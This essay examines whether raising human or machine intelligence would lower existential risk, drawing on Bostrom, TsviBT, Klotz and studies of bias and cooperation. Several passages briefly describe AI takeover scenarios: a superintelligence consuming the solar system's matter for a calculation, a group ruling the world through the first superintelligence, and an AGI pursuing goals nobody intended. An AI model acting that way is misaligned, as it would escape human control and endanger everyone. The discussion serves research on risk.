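# Whether greater intelligence would reduce existential risk, and who would have to hold it

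## Existential risk, intelligence and the ways to raise it

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. One proposal for reducing such risks is to raise intelligence, either by making people better at solving hard problems or by building machines that solve the problems for them. Supporters hold that humanity is short of ideas for preventing engineered pandemics, nuclear war and disasters from artificial intelligence (AI). Critics reply that a general rise in ability could also help people cause such disasters, for example by engineering a pandemic. Much of the dispute is about who would gain the extra ability and what they would do with it.

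### Existential risk

The usual definition comes from Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted dangers by how many people they affect, how badly, and how probably. A risk is existential if it is global and the bad outcome would either wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A conventional world war would not qualify, nor would a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years, because humanity could eventually recover from either. A world government that froze all progress and could not be overthrown would qualify even if nobody died. Never developing advanced technology would also qualify, so under this definition humanity cannot make itself safe by halting technological progress.

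What counts as an existential risk also depends on what people know. Before the first atomic test, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. This was physically impossible, but nobody could yet be sure, so Bostrom counts the test as the first human-made existential risk. Doing the calculations can reduce some risks of this kind.

Existential risks have three sorts of cause:

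- Natural events. An asteroid large enough to end human life would probably measure 3 to 10 kilometres across. Bodies of one kilometre or more strike about once in half a million years, by the estimate that Bostrom gives.
- Accidents. Australian researchers who wanted a contraceptive virus for pest control produced a modified mousepox that killed every unvaccinated mouse, and half of the vaccinated ones. It does not affect humans, but a similar slip with a human virus could be far worse.
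- Deliberate destruction. A tyrant or terrorist might one day design a virus that spreads unnoticed for a long time and then kills most of those it has infected.

A catastrophe can be partly deliberate and partly accidental. States build nuclear arsenals on purpose, but once the missiles are on hair-trigger alert, a false alarm could start a war.

Human activity accounts for most of the danger. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), Bostrom argued that people have survived volcanoes and meteors for tens of thousands of years and are unlikely to be wiped out by them in the next hundred, but have no such record with designer pathogens or superintelligent machines. He had earlier thought it misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25 percent. That was a subjective opinion, and he later acknowledged that people who consider the threats severe may be more likely to write books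 about them. The difference between natural and human causes matters more here than the estimate. Greater intelligence would not make an asteroid more dangerous and might help people deflect it. But it could also help people make viral weapons, since the skills needed overlap with those for making vaccines, a problem specialists call dual use.

### What intelligence includes and what it leaves out

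Intelligence here means the ability to solve problems whose difficulty lies in thinking, such as finding a proof, designing a vaccine or foreseeing how a treaty will fail. IQ tests measure part of this ability in people. Intelligence in this sense does not include kindness, self-control or good aims. In an example Bostrom gave in 2002, the makers of a superintelligence, an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field, ask it to solve a mathematical problem. It turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. The harm comes from the bad goal its makers gave it, not from a fault in its problem-solving.

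Wisdom is harder to separate from intelligence than good motives are. In ordinary use it means judgement about which problems deserve solving and which risks are not worth taking. Some critics would rather increase wisdom than intelligence. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), an essay defending human intelligence amplification (making people themselves more intelligent), replies that judgement is itself a difficult mental task and that even values depend on understanding. This is partly right, since people cannot weigh a consequence they failed to foresee. But people can also foresee a harm and cause it anyway. The essay concedes that people sell cigarettes and leaded petrol, and that more ability would let them sell more.

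A group's ability also differs from that of its members. *Why Augmenting Collective Intelligence is Easier than Augmenting Individual Intelligence* gives as examples the Linux operating system, Wikipedia and the chess game that Garry Kasparov played against an internet crowd. In each, many people of ordinary or uneven ability pooled their work through a system that kept the good contributions. Groups can also do worse than their members. Bostrom notes that observers predicted the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union, and it happened anyway. The two governments lacked a way to act on the prediction together, and a few more IQ points on each side might not have given them one.

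### The means of enhancement

Intelligence enhancement is any technology that raises the problem-solving ability available to people. Education is the oldest form, if writing and schooling count as technologies. Cascio (2009) points out in *The Nöoscene* that two familiar drugs, caffeine and nicotine, are also cognitive enhancers. He expected stronger drugs to arrive as medical treatments, and some of them to be sold later at any pharmacy.

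Genetic methods work on the next generation, at least at first. In embryo selection, a clinic fertilises several eggs and reads the DNA of each embryo, and the parents choose one whose genetic variants are associated with higher intelligence. Gene editing changes the DNA, so a child can have variants that neither parent carries.

Brain implants would connect the nervous system directly to a computer. Cascio doubted that many people would want one, because it would soon be obsolete but still in their head. He thought external devices already did much of the same work through typing and pointing.

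AI appears on the list in two forms. One is a tool that answers a person's questions and leaves that person to decide what to do with the answers. The other is a system that is given a goal, then chooses and carries out the steps itself. Superintelligence would be the most advanced form of the second. According to one reply in Edge's collection *What Will Change Everything?* (2009), a superintelligence would quickly develop medical nanotechnology, and also "weapons of all kinds". The reply leaves open whether the result would be good or bad.

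Ways of raising intelligence differ in how the new ability spreads. An enhanced person has their own aims and can work in only one place at a time. A developer can copy an AI system onto as many computers as it can pay for, and every copy will have the same strengths and faults.

### Holding a capability

The holder of a capability is the person, group, company or state that decides how it is used. Holding a capability is different from owning it, having access to it or benefiting from it. Suppose a company builds an AI system that designs drugs. The company owns the system, sets the terms of use and can switch it off. A university laboratory pays for access, and its chemists decide what to ask the system, within the company's terms. A patient who takes the resulting drug may benefit more than anyone else, but has no say in how the system is used.

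In this case the company and the laboratory hold the capability jointly. A promise to "share" such a system could mean selling part of the company, opening the service to more laboratories or giving the drugs away, which have quite different consequences for safety. Opening the service to more laboratories would give some people the means to make a poison unless the company's checks stopped them, while giving the drugs away would not. If the company releases the system as an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, every user holds the capability and the company can no longer take it back.

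Human ability is harder to fit into this scheme. A chemist cannot sell her talent outright, though the employer or government that pays her often decides what she works on. With embryo selection, parents choose the embryo, but the child grows up to have the resulting ability. An AI system that acts on its own is harder still to classify, because if it pursues a goal that nobody intended, then for practical purposes no person or institution holds the capability.

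How many people hold greater intelligence matters, as well as who they are. In 2002, Bostrom described how a small group in control of the first superintelligence might form a world government by choosing the system's goals, and the future would then reflect only that group's values. He counted this as an existential disaster if those values were narrow enough, even if everyone survived.

### Where the proposal came from

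The idea that greater intelligence could reduce existential risk is older than the term "existential risk". I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked on code-breaking machines during the Second World War, opened his 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". He meant a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. He wrote that it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Writers who quote him tend to omit that condition. Barrat reports in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that, as Good's longtime assistant recalled, Good later changed his mind about the intelligence explosion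 he had predicted.

Bostrom's 2002 paper extended the idea to people. It discussed differential technological development, the policy of speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. Bostrom named "intelligence augmentation, information technology, and surveillance" as technologies that could reduce a wide range of risks. They could make people "smarter individually and collectively" and make regulation easier to enforce. He thought there was at first sight a strong case for pursuing them as vigorously as possible, though he added in a footnote that enhancement can also make "evil persons better at pursuing their wicked ambitions". He still thought these technologies were, on balance, well worth promoting, but he did not show how he had weighed the benefits against the harms.

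Roko (2009) discussed the proposal more fully in *Intelligence enhancement as existential risk mitigation*, posted in June on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality. Roko, who wrote under that name only, suggested that a cognitive enhancer for general use might be the best way to tackle the whole range of risks. He was thinking more of voters than of scientists. He argued that if the average voter gained about one standard deviation (15 IQ points), politicians would have more reason to argue from evidence. His main example was the American subsidy for corn ethanol, which he thought voters would have rejected had they understood how little sunlight the plant turns into fuel. This example concerns a mistake in energy policy, and he was guessing when he extended it to extinction risks.

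One commenter thought that most people could follow the ethanol argument but did not care enough to look it up. Another pointed out that brighter people would also be better at "potentially world-destroying things" such as AI and virus research, but leaned towards thinking that the protective effect would be somewhat larger. Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, agreed with Roko about the political effects. He cited a study by the psychologist Heiner Rindermann in which education and cognitive ability did more for democracy and the rule of law than national income did. Sandberg said he did not know whether enhancement would reduce existential risk, though he thought it would probably help people discover risks and lessen them.

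The futurist Jamais Cascio reached a much larger audience that summer with *Get Smarter* (2009), the article in *The Atlantic* from which the abridgement comes. He borrowed a thesis from the neurophysiologist William Calvin. According to Live Science's *How Global Catastrophe Could Make Us Smarter*, the thesis is that human language and foresight evolved in response to catastrophes such as the Toba supervolcano, which forced early humans to find new ways of getting food. Cascio proposed that people could again become smarter in response to the dangers of this century, using technology and drugs instead of waiting for evolution. The dangers he listed, quoted in Zenpundit's *Get Smarter Futurism*, include the end of fossil fuels and a fragile food supply. Most of them could cause great suffering without being existential in Bostrom's sense.

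Cascio also suspected that a stand-alone artificial mind would have only narrow uses, a guess that the general-purpose AI systems of the 2020s have made hard to defend. He said little about who would control the new abilities. Andy Ross, who edited the abridged version, raised that question in a note beneath it. He expected organised intelligence to take the form of corporate power and thought the totalitarian dangers were overwhelming.

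By 2025, wide access had become a condition within the argument for amplification itself. *HIA and X-risk part 1* defends amplification partly with the reversal test, which asks whether making people less intelligent would make them safer, but one of its main claims depends on wide availability. If only a few people had access, a minority with deviant morals might capture the technology, or those with access might become such a minority. The majority would be better able to restrain such a group if nearly everyone had access. This claim about amplified people may not apply to AI systems, because a single user of a powerful one could do great harm before any majority had time to react.

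The two questions are therefore whether more intelligence lowers existential risk and, if that depends on who has it, who would need to have it.

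## The argument that more intelligence would lower the risk

The argument for raising intelligence needs five premises:

1. Some grave risks persist because nobody knows how to remove them.
2. More intelligence finds solutions.
3. It helps protection more than it helps destruction.
4. It arrives in time.
5. Those who hold it use it for protection.

The conclusion depends on all five premises. A vaccine design saves few people, for example, if it comes after the pandemic or if a government keeps it secret. If each premise independently had an 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only about 33 percent. Later sections test premises 3 to 5 against evidence on people and AI systems. Premises 1 and 2 are easier to defend, but they imply less than supporters sometimes think.

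### Dangers that lack a solution

In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, TsviBT lists things that nobody knows how to do, mostly concerning artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human mental work. Nobody knows how to make sure that an AGI would pursue the aims its developers intend (a problem called AI alignment), or how to persuade nearly everyone not to build one for a century. Bostrom and Ord (2006) mention in *The Reversal Test*, a paper on the ethics of human enhancement, that there may also be threats people have not yet understood, and that a more intelligent humanity might foresee them.

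Premise 1 requires only that some risks are like this, so alignment alone would make it true. Other risks fit less well. Finding the remaining large asteroids depends more on telescopes and money than on new ideas. Governments already know how to dismantle a nuclear warhead, but they lack a way to verify that their rivals have done the same, and some want to keep their arsenals anyway.

TsviBT would count much of this as a shortage of ideas too. The essay extends its reply about judgement and values to public disapproval of dangerous research, which it says would also take hard thinking to bring about. The reply has some merit. Somebody has to invent a way for inspectors to confirm that a warhead is real without learning its design, and that would remove one obstacle to disarmament. But a government that values its arsenal will not give it up just because inspections have improved. The same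 reply could also be made to almost any objection, since any failure can be blamed on a solution that nobody has thought of yet.

### What a one percent gain would be worth

The best-known support for premise 2 is a calculation by Bostrom (2008) in *Three Ways to Advance Science*, a short piece for the *Nature* podcast. He argued that the most useful discoveries are those that speed up other discoveries, as the microscope and statistics did. He then imagined a cheap, safe drug that improved all-round mental performance by 1 percent. No single user would notice much, but if all of the world's 10 million scientists took it, he wrote, science would speed up by about as much as if 100,000 new scientists had joined.

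If 10,000,000 scientists each produce an average of q a year, and the drug raises each scientist's output by 1%, total yearly output rises by 0.01 × 10,000,000 × q. That is 100,000q, or what 100,000 average scientists produce in a year without the drug.

The estimate that the drug would be equivalent to adding 100,000 scientists assumes that a 1 percent gain in ability produces a 1 percent gain in output. But IQ scores rank people against one another, so "one percent more intelligent" has no settled meaning, and nobody has measured how scientific output would respond. The drug would be equivalent to adding 30,000 scientists if output rose by 0.3 percent, or 300,000 if it rose by 3 percent.

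80,000 Hours' *3 Ways to Advance Science* (2012), a later version of the piece, changed "roughly the same amount" to "at least the same amount" and added that the true effect was probably much greater. One possible reason is that only very able people can solve some problems, however many others work on them. On the usual bell curve for IQ, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, about 32 people in a million score above 160. If everyone gained one point, about 42 would. Tests are unreliable that far from the average, so this is only an illustration of how a gain too small to notice in one person could increase the number of people at the top by about a third.

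Bostrom's calculation also assumes that total progress is the sum of scientists' individual output. Even without this assumption, if progress depends only on N × q, making scientists 1 percent better has the same effect as adding 1 percent more scientists. But the drug is worth 100,000 times the average scientist's contribution, as Bostrom claims, only if extra work yields as much as existing work. Laboratories often duplicate one another, and the easier discoveries tend to come first. If progress grows with the square root of total effort, for example, 1 percent more effort gives about half a percent more progress, and the drug is worth about 50,000 average contributions. Better ideas also need equipment, money and patients for trials, which the drug doesn't supply.

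Even at half the claimed value, the drug would be remarkable. Premise 2 requires only a gain in solutions large enough to matter, which seems likely for a broad enhancement. For superintelligence, the premise is nearly true by definition, as the reply in Edge's collection noted.

The calculation cannot show that the solutions would be the ones humanity needs. Bostrom's piece was about the progress of science and did not discuss safety. Hot Air's *The case for radically enhancing humanity* (2018) applied his figure to existential risks, suggesting that faster science would improve humanity's chances against supervolcanoes, infectious diseases and asteroids, but conceded that it could also have disadvantages. An all-round gain would benefit each field in proportion to the number of people already in it, adding the equivalent of ten scientists to the 1,000 who study a danger and a hundred to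 a weapons programme that employs 10,000.

### The reversal test

More intelligence might therefore produce both more solutions and more dangers. Bostrom and Ord proposed a way to argue about the balance without predicting it.

Some people think that a medically safe rise in human intelligence would have bad consequences overall. Most of them would also deny that a safe fall in intelligence would have good ones. Together, these views imply that intelligence is at a local optimum, a point from which a small move in either direction makes things worse. A quantity that can take many values has few such points, so it would be a coincidence if human intelligence were at one. Anyone who holds both views therefore needs to explain why it is there. If they can't, Bostrom and Ord suspect status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it is the existing one.

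They cite evidence that this bias is common. In one study, researchers asked Californian electricity customers to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. Of the customers who had reliable service, 60.2 percent preferred to keep it, and 5.7 percent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that another group had. Of that group, 58.3 percent preferred to keep their service, and 5.8 percent chose the reliable one. These results are a good reason to look for the bias in debates about enhancement, but they cannot show that any particular critic has it.

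TsviBT applies the test to existential risk. Making many people less intelligent would not lower the risk, and the present level of intelligence is unlikely to be the best one, so raising it would probably lower the risk. TsviBT adds that this is not really a proof.

The argument is weaker when it is applied only to existential risk. Bostrom and Ord asked about consequences overall, and almost everyone agrees that a less intelligent population would be worse off overall. It is much less obvious that such a population would be more likely to die out. Someone can think that lead in the water supply is terrible and also that a species unable to build hydrogen bombs is safe from them. They think that risk rises with intelligence and would fall if intelligence fell, so they don't have to explain why the current level would happen to be the safest.

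The dispute can be drawn as a curve, with intelligence on the horizontal axis and existential risk on the vertical one. Unless humanity stands at the lowest point or on a flat stretch, the curve slopes up or down from here. TsviBT reasonably rules out the lowest point. But the direction of the slope rests entirely on the claim that less intelligence would not lower the risk, which critics deny.

The best defence of the argument is that a less intelligent humanity would still have its warheads and its published methods for altering viruses, and the people in charge of them would probably make more mistakes. Over many thousands of years, it would also be less likely to deflect an asteroid. But it would invent new weapons more slowly, and the worst dangers of the century may be ones nobody has built yet. The argument is therefore convincing for dangers that already exist but doubtful for new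 ones.

The effect of intelligence on risk can also change direction as intelligence increases. Risk might rise until people can build some weapon and fall again once they can defend against it, in which case a small gain in intelligence would do harm and a large one would do good. The opposite is just as possible. Bostrom and Ord accept in a footnote that their test is less conclusive for very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain an optimum than a narrow one. The test works best for something like the 1 percent drug and is of little use for judging superintelligence.

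Past gains in IQ allow a rough check of this argument. Americans gained about 22 IQ points between 1932 and 2002, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Too Smart for Our Own Good*, while the average number of international conflicts under way each year fell from six in the 1950s to less than one in the new millennium. The article reasonably concludes that rising intelligence does not inevitably lead to more violence. But the same seventy years included the Second World War and the invention of nuclear weapons. Although wars between states became rarer, the worst possible war, which is the one that matters for extinction, became far more destructive.

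### Adaptation and the dangers of the change itself

Some opponents argue that the present level of intelligence might be best because evolution has already tuned it. Bostrom and Ord reply that the conditions have changed. A larger brain once needed food that people could not spare, and a larger head made birth more dangerous, but food is now plentiful in rich countries and surgeons can perform caesareans. Evolution may also have missed useful combinations of genes, and it favours reproduction rather than human welfare. *Wisdom of the Established Pattern*, a bioethics article, objects that this reasoning gives the present state of nature no weight in its own right. That is true, but a trait's long history is evidence in its favour only if the conditions that shaped it still hold.

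Institutions' adaptation to the present level of ability is harder to dismiss. Laws, examinations and safety rules rest on assumptions about what people can do. If a biosecurity agency assumes that only a trained team with a large laboratory could make a dangerous virus, it will watch large laboratories. If ability then rose enough for one person to do the same work at home, the agency's rules would fail before anyone had written new ones. This matters even if the present level is not ideal, because society has arranged its defences around it.

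Bostrom and Ord treat such problems as transition costs. Schools might have to rewrite their curricula and legislators their tax codes, but only once, and the benefits of greater intelligence would be permanent. This reply works for curricula but not for extinction, which would leave nobody to enjoy the benefits. They give a better answer in a separate discussion of risk, where they point out that a cautious decision must also take into account the dangers of leaving intelligence as it is, including pandemics that a more capable humanity might have stopped. That is right, but it means estimating the risks of both options, which the reversal test was supposed to make unnecessary.

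Bostrom and Ord also devised a double reversal test to account for transition costs. In their example, a chemical gets into the water supply and causes mild brain damage. Doctors offset the damage with a permanent gene therapy, so intelligence stays where it was. Years later the chemical starts to disappear, and people will gradually become more intelligent than before. They argue that surely no one should poison the water again to prevent this, so the higher level of intelligence must be acceptable even after counting the transition costs.

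The example is persuasive about small, gradual gains. But most people would probably refuse to poison the water more because damaging brains is wrong than because they expect it to affect extinction risk. Bostrom and Ord ask readers to set such moral rules aside and judge only the consequences, which is hard when the case involves mass poisoning. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues more generally that opponents can meet the burden of proof in a way Bostrom and Ord overlooked, and that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than they thought.

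### Whether protection gains more than destruction

TsviBT also argues that good outcomes are harder to bring about than bad ones, which bears directly on premise 3. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but healing the patient takes knowledge of where to cut, what to do next and how to care for the wound. Piling up nuclear material until it melts down is easier than building a reactor that produces usable power. TsviBT thinks AI is similar, and that a system that wreaks havoc is much easier to build than one that benefits humanity. If good outcomes take more understanding, a shortage of intelligence holds them back the most, so extra intelligence should help them the most.

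A critic can accept these examples and still conclude that more intelligence would raise the risk. If destruction takes fewer ideas than protection, a small gain in intelligence may be enough for destruction but not for protection.

Whether more intelligence would lower the risk depends on what people can already do. Suppose that making a certain weapon takes one level of ability and defending against it takes a higher level. States passed the lower level for nuclear weapons long ago, so greater ability would mainly bring better protection. Nobody is known to have reached the lower level for a designer virus that spreads unnoticed. In that case, greater ability would bring the weapon before the defence, and the period between the two could be the most dangerous.

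Ability also differs from person to person, so a general rise in intelligence adds people able to design the weapon as well as people able to design the defence. Suppose, for illustration, that IQ again rises by one point, and that the weapon needs a designer with an IQ of 130 and the defence needs one with 160.

| | Able to design the weapon | Able to design the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Per million people, before | about 22,750 | about 32 |
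| Per million people, after | about 26,600 | about 42 |
| Increase in percent | about 17 | about 32 |
| Increase in people per million | about 3,850 | about 10 |

The harder task gains more in percentage terms, as TsviBT's argument predicts, but the easier task gains far more people. Neither figure is conclusive. Almost none of the 3,850 would want to build such a weapon, and most would lack the laboratory. A single good defence could protect everybody if its inventors shared it. But if one determined person is enough to cause a catastrophe, the number of people who could do it matters more than the percentage increase.

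The comparison between great goods and great harms also leaves out the most common way to stay safe, which is to not do something dangerous. A laboratory needs no brilliant idea to avoid releasing a new pathogen, because it can choose not to make one. However, getting every laboratory in the world to make that choice may require several brilliant ideas.

TsviBT's remaining argument concerns problems that allow only one attempt. If the first AGI kills everyone, its makers cannot learn from the mistake. A country cannot run fifty constitutions side by side for a century to see which works. People have to solve such problems by thinking, because trial and error is too slow or too dangerous. People who merely want a large effect, good or bad, can usually keep trying. For example, an AI developer whose system doesn't work can adjust it and run it again. So intelligence should be more useful to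 those who need to succeed the first time, who TsviBT thinks are mostly the people trying to do good.

This is a better argument than the one about narrow targets, because it explains why thought in particular should favour protection. But it has exceptions on both sides. A terrorist whose first failure leads to arrest also gets only one attempt, and would gain a great deal from better planning. Defenders can often practise. Vaccine developers run trials on animals and small groups, and alignment researchers experiment on AI systems too weak to threaten anybody. People disagree about how much those experiments reveal about far more capable systems. If they reveal little, alignment is close to the single-attempt problem that TsviBT describes, and foresight matters a great deal.

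### The view that intelligence itself is the danger

*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026) rejects the assumption that general intelligence helps a species survive. It argues that nobody has shown this, and that general intelligence may be the only biological strategy that endangers the species that has it. Klotz calls this the existential risk paradox. He thinks even a well-aligned AGI would have this problem, because the power to change the world tends to exceed the power to predict the results.

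Part of Klotz's evidence is how long different organisms have existed. Horseshoe crabs have existed for over 450 million years and cyanobacteria for at least 2.7 billion, while *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000. But this compares one species with whole groups. Klotz counts *Limulus* "and related genera" together as horseshoe crabs, but counts humans without the other primates or mammals. He also acknowledges survivorship bias, since the comparison omits the many lineages that died out. The asteroid that killed the large dinosaurs 66 million years ago eliminated about 76 percent of all species, and none of those had general intelligence either.

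Klotz then treats mass extinctions as natural experiments. Survivors of the asteroid tended to be small, to eat many kinds of food and to shelter in burrows or water. Palaeontologists do not find that larger brains helped. This is good evidence that slightly more intelligent dinosaurs would have died too, but we can infer very little from it about a species that can track asteroids. He concedes that no animal in these extinctions was intelligent enough to foresee the impact, let alone prevent it.

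The evidence on living animals is mixed. Klotz cites a study by Sol and colleagues in which birds with relatively large brains were less likely to die in the wild. He also cites one by Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues in which larger-brained mammals faced a greater risk of extinction. Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues attributed this to slow reproduction, because large brains mean longer pregnancies, later weaning and smaller litters. That disadvantage comes from growing a large brain, so it would not apply to an adult who took a drug or to a computer.

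The paradox itself has more weight. Humans have created several ways of destroying themselves, most of them within the last century, and no other species has done anything comparable. Klotz argues that this follows from the nature of intelligence, since every major capability it gives brings a corresponding existential risk. Many capabilities do, and the clearest example is nuclear physics, which made nuclear weapons possible. But "every" is too strong, because it is hard to say what new risk came from cataloguing asteroids or from calculating that an atomic bomb would not ignite the atmosphere.

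Even so, the paradox does not answer the question policymakers face, because it compares a species that has general intelligence with species that do not. Humanity already has general intelligence, along with the weapons, and cannot give that intelligence up. People may still need intelligence to remove the dangers it created. Klotz calls the claim that intelligence can prevent extinction the most compelling objection to his case. He answers that no generally intelligent species has yet shown that it can do this, and that intelligence seems to create existential risks faster than it provides ways to control them.

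His claim about speed bears most on the five premises. If dangerous abilities regularly come before the defences against them, a general rise in intelligence would bring forward both the next danger and the defence against it. One species is too small a sample to establish a law, but this sequence has happened at least once. Physicists built nuclear weapons within a few years of discovering fission, and more than eighty years later nobody has a reliable defence against a large nuclear attack.

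## Whether more intelligent people make fewer errors and cooperate more

Even if dangerous inventions tend to come before the defences against them, people might survive until those defences exist by handling the inventions carefully. Supporters of enhancement expect more intelligent people to be better at this because they would make fewer mistakes, cooperate more and choose better governments. Nobody has raised the intelligence of a large group and observed the results. Nearly all the relevant studies compare people who already differ in ability, and those with high scores also tend to have had more money, better health and longer schooling.

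### Accidents and early death

In 1947 nearly every eleven-year-old in Scotland sat the same intelligence test. *Childhood IQ and survival to 79* analysed the records of 66,616 of them, 94 percent of those who took part, to see who had lived to 79. A child who scored one standard deviation above another was about 20 percent less likely to die at any given age (a hazard ratio of 0.80). The score was still a poor predictor of any one child's survival, because those still alive had averaged only 3.7 points more than those who had died (38.4 against 34.7), on a test with a standard deviation of about 16.

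Calvin, Batty and colleagues (2017), in *Childhood intelligence in relation to major causes of death*, linked the childhood intelligence scores of 33,536 men and 32,229 women from the same survey to their causes of death. Higher scorers were less likely to die of injuries and most major diseases. Injury deaths are the closest measure of mistakes in these data.

But a clever child may avoid fatal accidents because she takes more care, or because she grows up to work in an office rather than on a building site. Everyday life also gives people plenty of warnings, and the person who makes the mistake is usually the one who gets hurt. A bad driver has many near misses before a fatal crash. A laboratory that stores a virus carelessly may have no accident for twenty years, and if it then has one, most of the victims will be strangers. The Scottish figures are reasonable evidence that ability helps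 people avoid familiar dangers, but we can learn little from them about rare ones.

### Biases that ability does not remove

Some errors hardly depend on ability at all. Stanovich and West (2008), in *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability*, ran seven studies and found that many of the best-known thinking biases did not correlate with cognitive ability. Several of these biases could be dangerous in people who manage dangerous technology:

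- Outcome bias is judging a decision by how it turned out. A director whose staff have skipped safety steps for ten years without an accident may conclude that the steps were unnecessary.
- Base-rate neglect is ignoring how common something is. If real missile attacks almost never happen, most alarms will be false, even from a very accurate warning system.
- The sunk-cost effect is continuing with something because of what it has already cost, as a government might with a failing weapons programme.
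- Myside bias is weighing evidence in favour of one's own opinions. Engineers may find more fault with a study that condemns their product than with an equally good study that clears it.

Many of the classic biases are largely independent of intelligence in experiments where each person sees only one version of a question, according to the British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss*. To test for framing effects, for example, researchers might tell one group that a treatment will save 200 of 600 patients and tell another that 400 of the 600 will die. The descriptions are equivalent, but people tend to like the treatment better when they hear the first. The design matters because a student who hears only one description has no reason to suspect a problem, so she has nothing to apply her intelligence to.

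The participants were also university students, who differ less in ability than the general population, and this makes any correlation look smaller. In a further experiment, Stanovich and West found that abler students were better at avoiding some biases. *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence* (Burgoyne et al., 2021) cites several studies in which scores on tests of rationality correlated positively with scores on tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about new problems. The evidence suggests that intelligence helps people solve a problem once they have noticed it, but helps them much less in noticing it.

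### Politically charged evidence

Able people might even be worse in one respect, if they use their skill to defend whatever their side believes. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, tested this on 1,111 American adults. They measured each person's numeracy, meaning skill and care in reasoning with numbers. They then showed each person a table of invented results about either a skin cream or a ban on carrying concealed handguns, and asked what the results implied.

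The table was hard to read correctly. *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* gives a version in which crime rose in 223 cities with gun control and fell in 75, and rose in 107 cities without gun control and fell in 21. These data favour gun control, because crime rose in 75 percent of the cities with it and 84 percent of the cities without it. But many people notice that 223 is the largest number and decide that gun control increases crime. Kahan and colleagues swapped the column headings for some participants, which reversed the correct answer without changing the numbers.

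Overall, 59 percent of participants misread the table. Of those with top numeracy scores, 75 percent were right about the skin cream but only 57 percent about the gun ban. Among people who had answered three of the nine numeracy questions correctly, those whose politics matched the gun data were 25 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly than those whose politics conflicted with it. Among people who had answered seven correctly, the gap was 45 points. The gap was wider because more numerate people did much better than less numerate people when the data supported their politics, but hardly better when it contradicted them. They still read the data at least as well as less numerate people, contrary to some retellings of the experiment.

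The wider gap has not replicated well. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) lists one independent success, six failures and three mixed results from attempts to repeat the experiment. Kahan and Peters had replied that small or unrepresentative samples might explain the failures, and a guest post in the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2017) questioned whether one of the failed replications was a convincing test.

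Stagnaro and colleagues designed their own replication to meet that criticism. They registered their plan in advance, recruited 2,355 people from a nationally representative American panel and confirmed with one of the original researchers that the panel was suitable. They also added four topics, including health care and illegal immigration. Numeracy improved accuracy by almost exactly the same amount whether or not the answer suited a person's politics. On gun control, politics made a difference of 19 percentage points among the less numerate half and 2 points among the more numerate half. This pattern is the reverse of what Kahan and colleagues found, though the contrast was not statistically significant.

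Studies of other topics give no clear support for the original result either. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, which used similar tables with 1,114 people, Democrats and Republicans did about equally well. In *Motivated reasoning about climate change*, more numerate people were better at comparing two invented studies, but the results were inconclusive on whether numeracy changed how much people favoured their own side.

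The Kahan experiment is therefore not proof that intelligence makes people more partisan. But in the replication, people were 9.3 percentage points more likely to be right when the answer suited their political side. More numerate people were more accurate overall, but this gap was about as large among them as among everyone else.

This weakens a hope that TsviBT expresses in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, that more intelligent AI developers would recognise sooner that their work could kill everyone. TsviBT compares them to someone who sees the first thousand cases of a pandemic, understands exponential growth and is immediately afraid. He accepts that very able people can deceive themselves, but thinks this is harder when a danger feels near and concrete, as it can to someone who understands it. For example, anyone who knows how HIV spreads would recoil from a needle that had just been in an infected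 person's arm.

The needle example shows how understanding can help people avoid harm, but doctors learned how HIV spreads from people who had caught it. There are no past cases of superintelligence to learn from. Developers whose careers are at stake can find reasons to doubt the risk, and more able developers may find better reasons.

### Cooperation when the game is repeated

Arms races resemble a game called the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, used these payoffs:

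| A player's payoff | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 48 | 12 |
| Player defects | 50 | 25 |

If two players play only once, each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. If both reason this way, they get 25 each instead of the 48 each they would get by cooperating.

Repeating the game can make cooperation worthwhile, because a partner can punish a defection in later rounds. In the main experiment, each round had a 75 percent chance of leading to another, so a game lasted four rounds on average. Suppose the partner will cooperate until the first defection and defect from then on. Steady cooperation earns 4 × 48 = 192 on average, while defecting from the start earns 50 + 3 × 25 = 125, so cooperation gains 67. If the partner defects every time, a player who cooperates in the first round and then stops loses only 25 − 12 = 13. Trying to cooperate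 is therefore worthwhile if the chance that the partner is the first kind of player is at least about 16 percent.

The experiment took place over two days at a British university. On the first day, students took Raven's test, which measures reasoning with abstract patterns. The researchers split them into a higher-scoring group and a lower-scoring group without telling them the basis for the split. On the second day, the students played many repeated games within their own group, with a new partner for each one. The full project, including variations, had 792 participants.

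Both groups cooperated at similar rates at first, but by the end the higher scorers were cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time and the lower scorers about 40 percent. The higher scorers were no more likely to say that they cooperated because it was right or because it felt nice. The clearest difference was that lower scorers were more likely to defect after both players had cooperated, which gained them two extra points but lost their partner's trust. Proto and colleagues compare this to goal neglect, in which people can state a rule but fail to follow it. Higher scorers punished defection at least as readily as lower scorers did.

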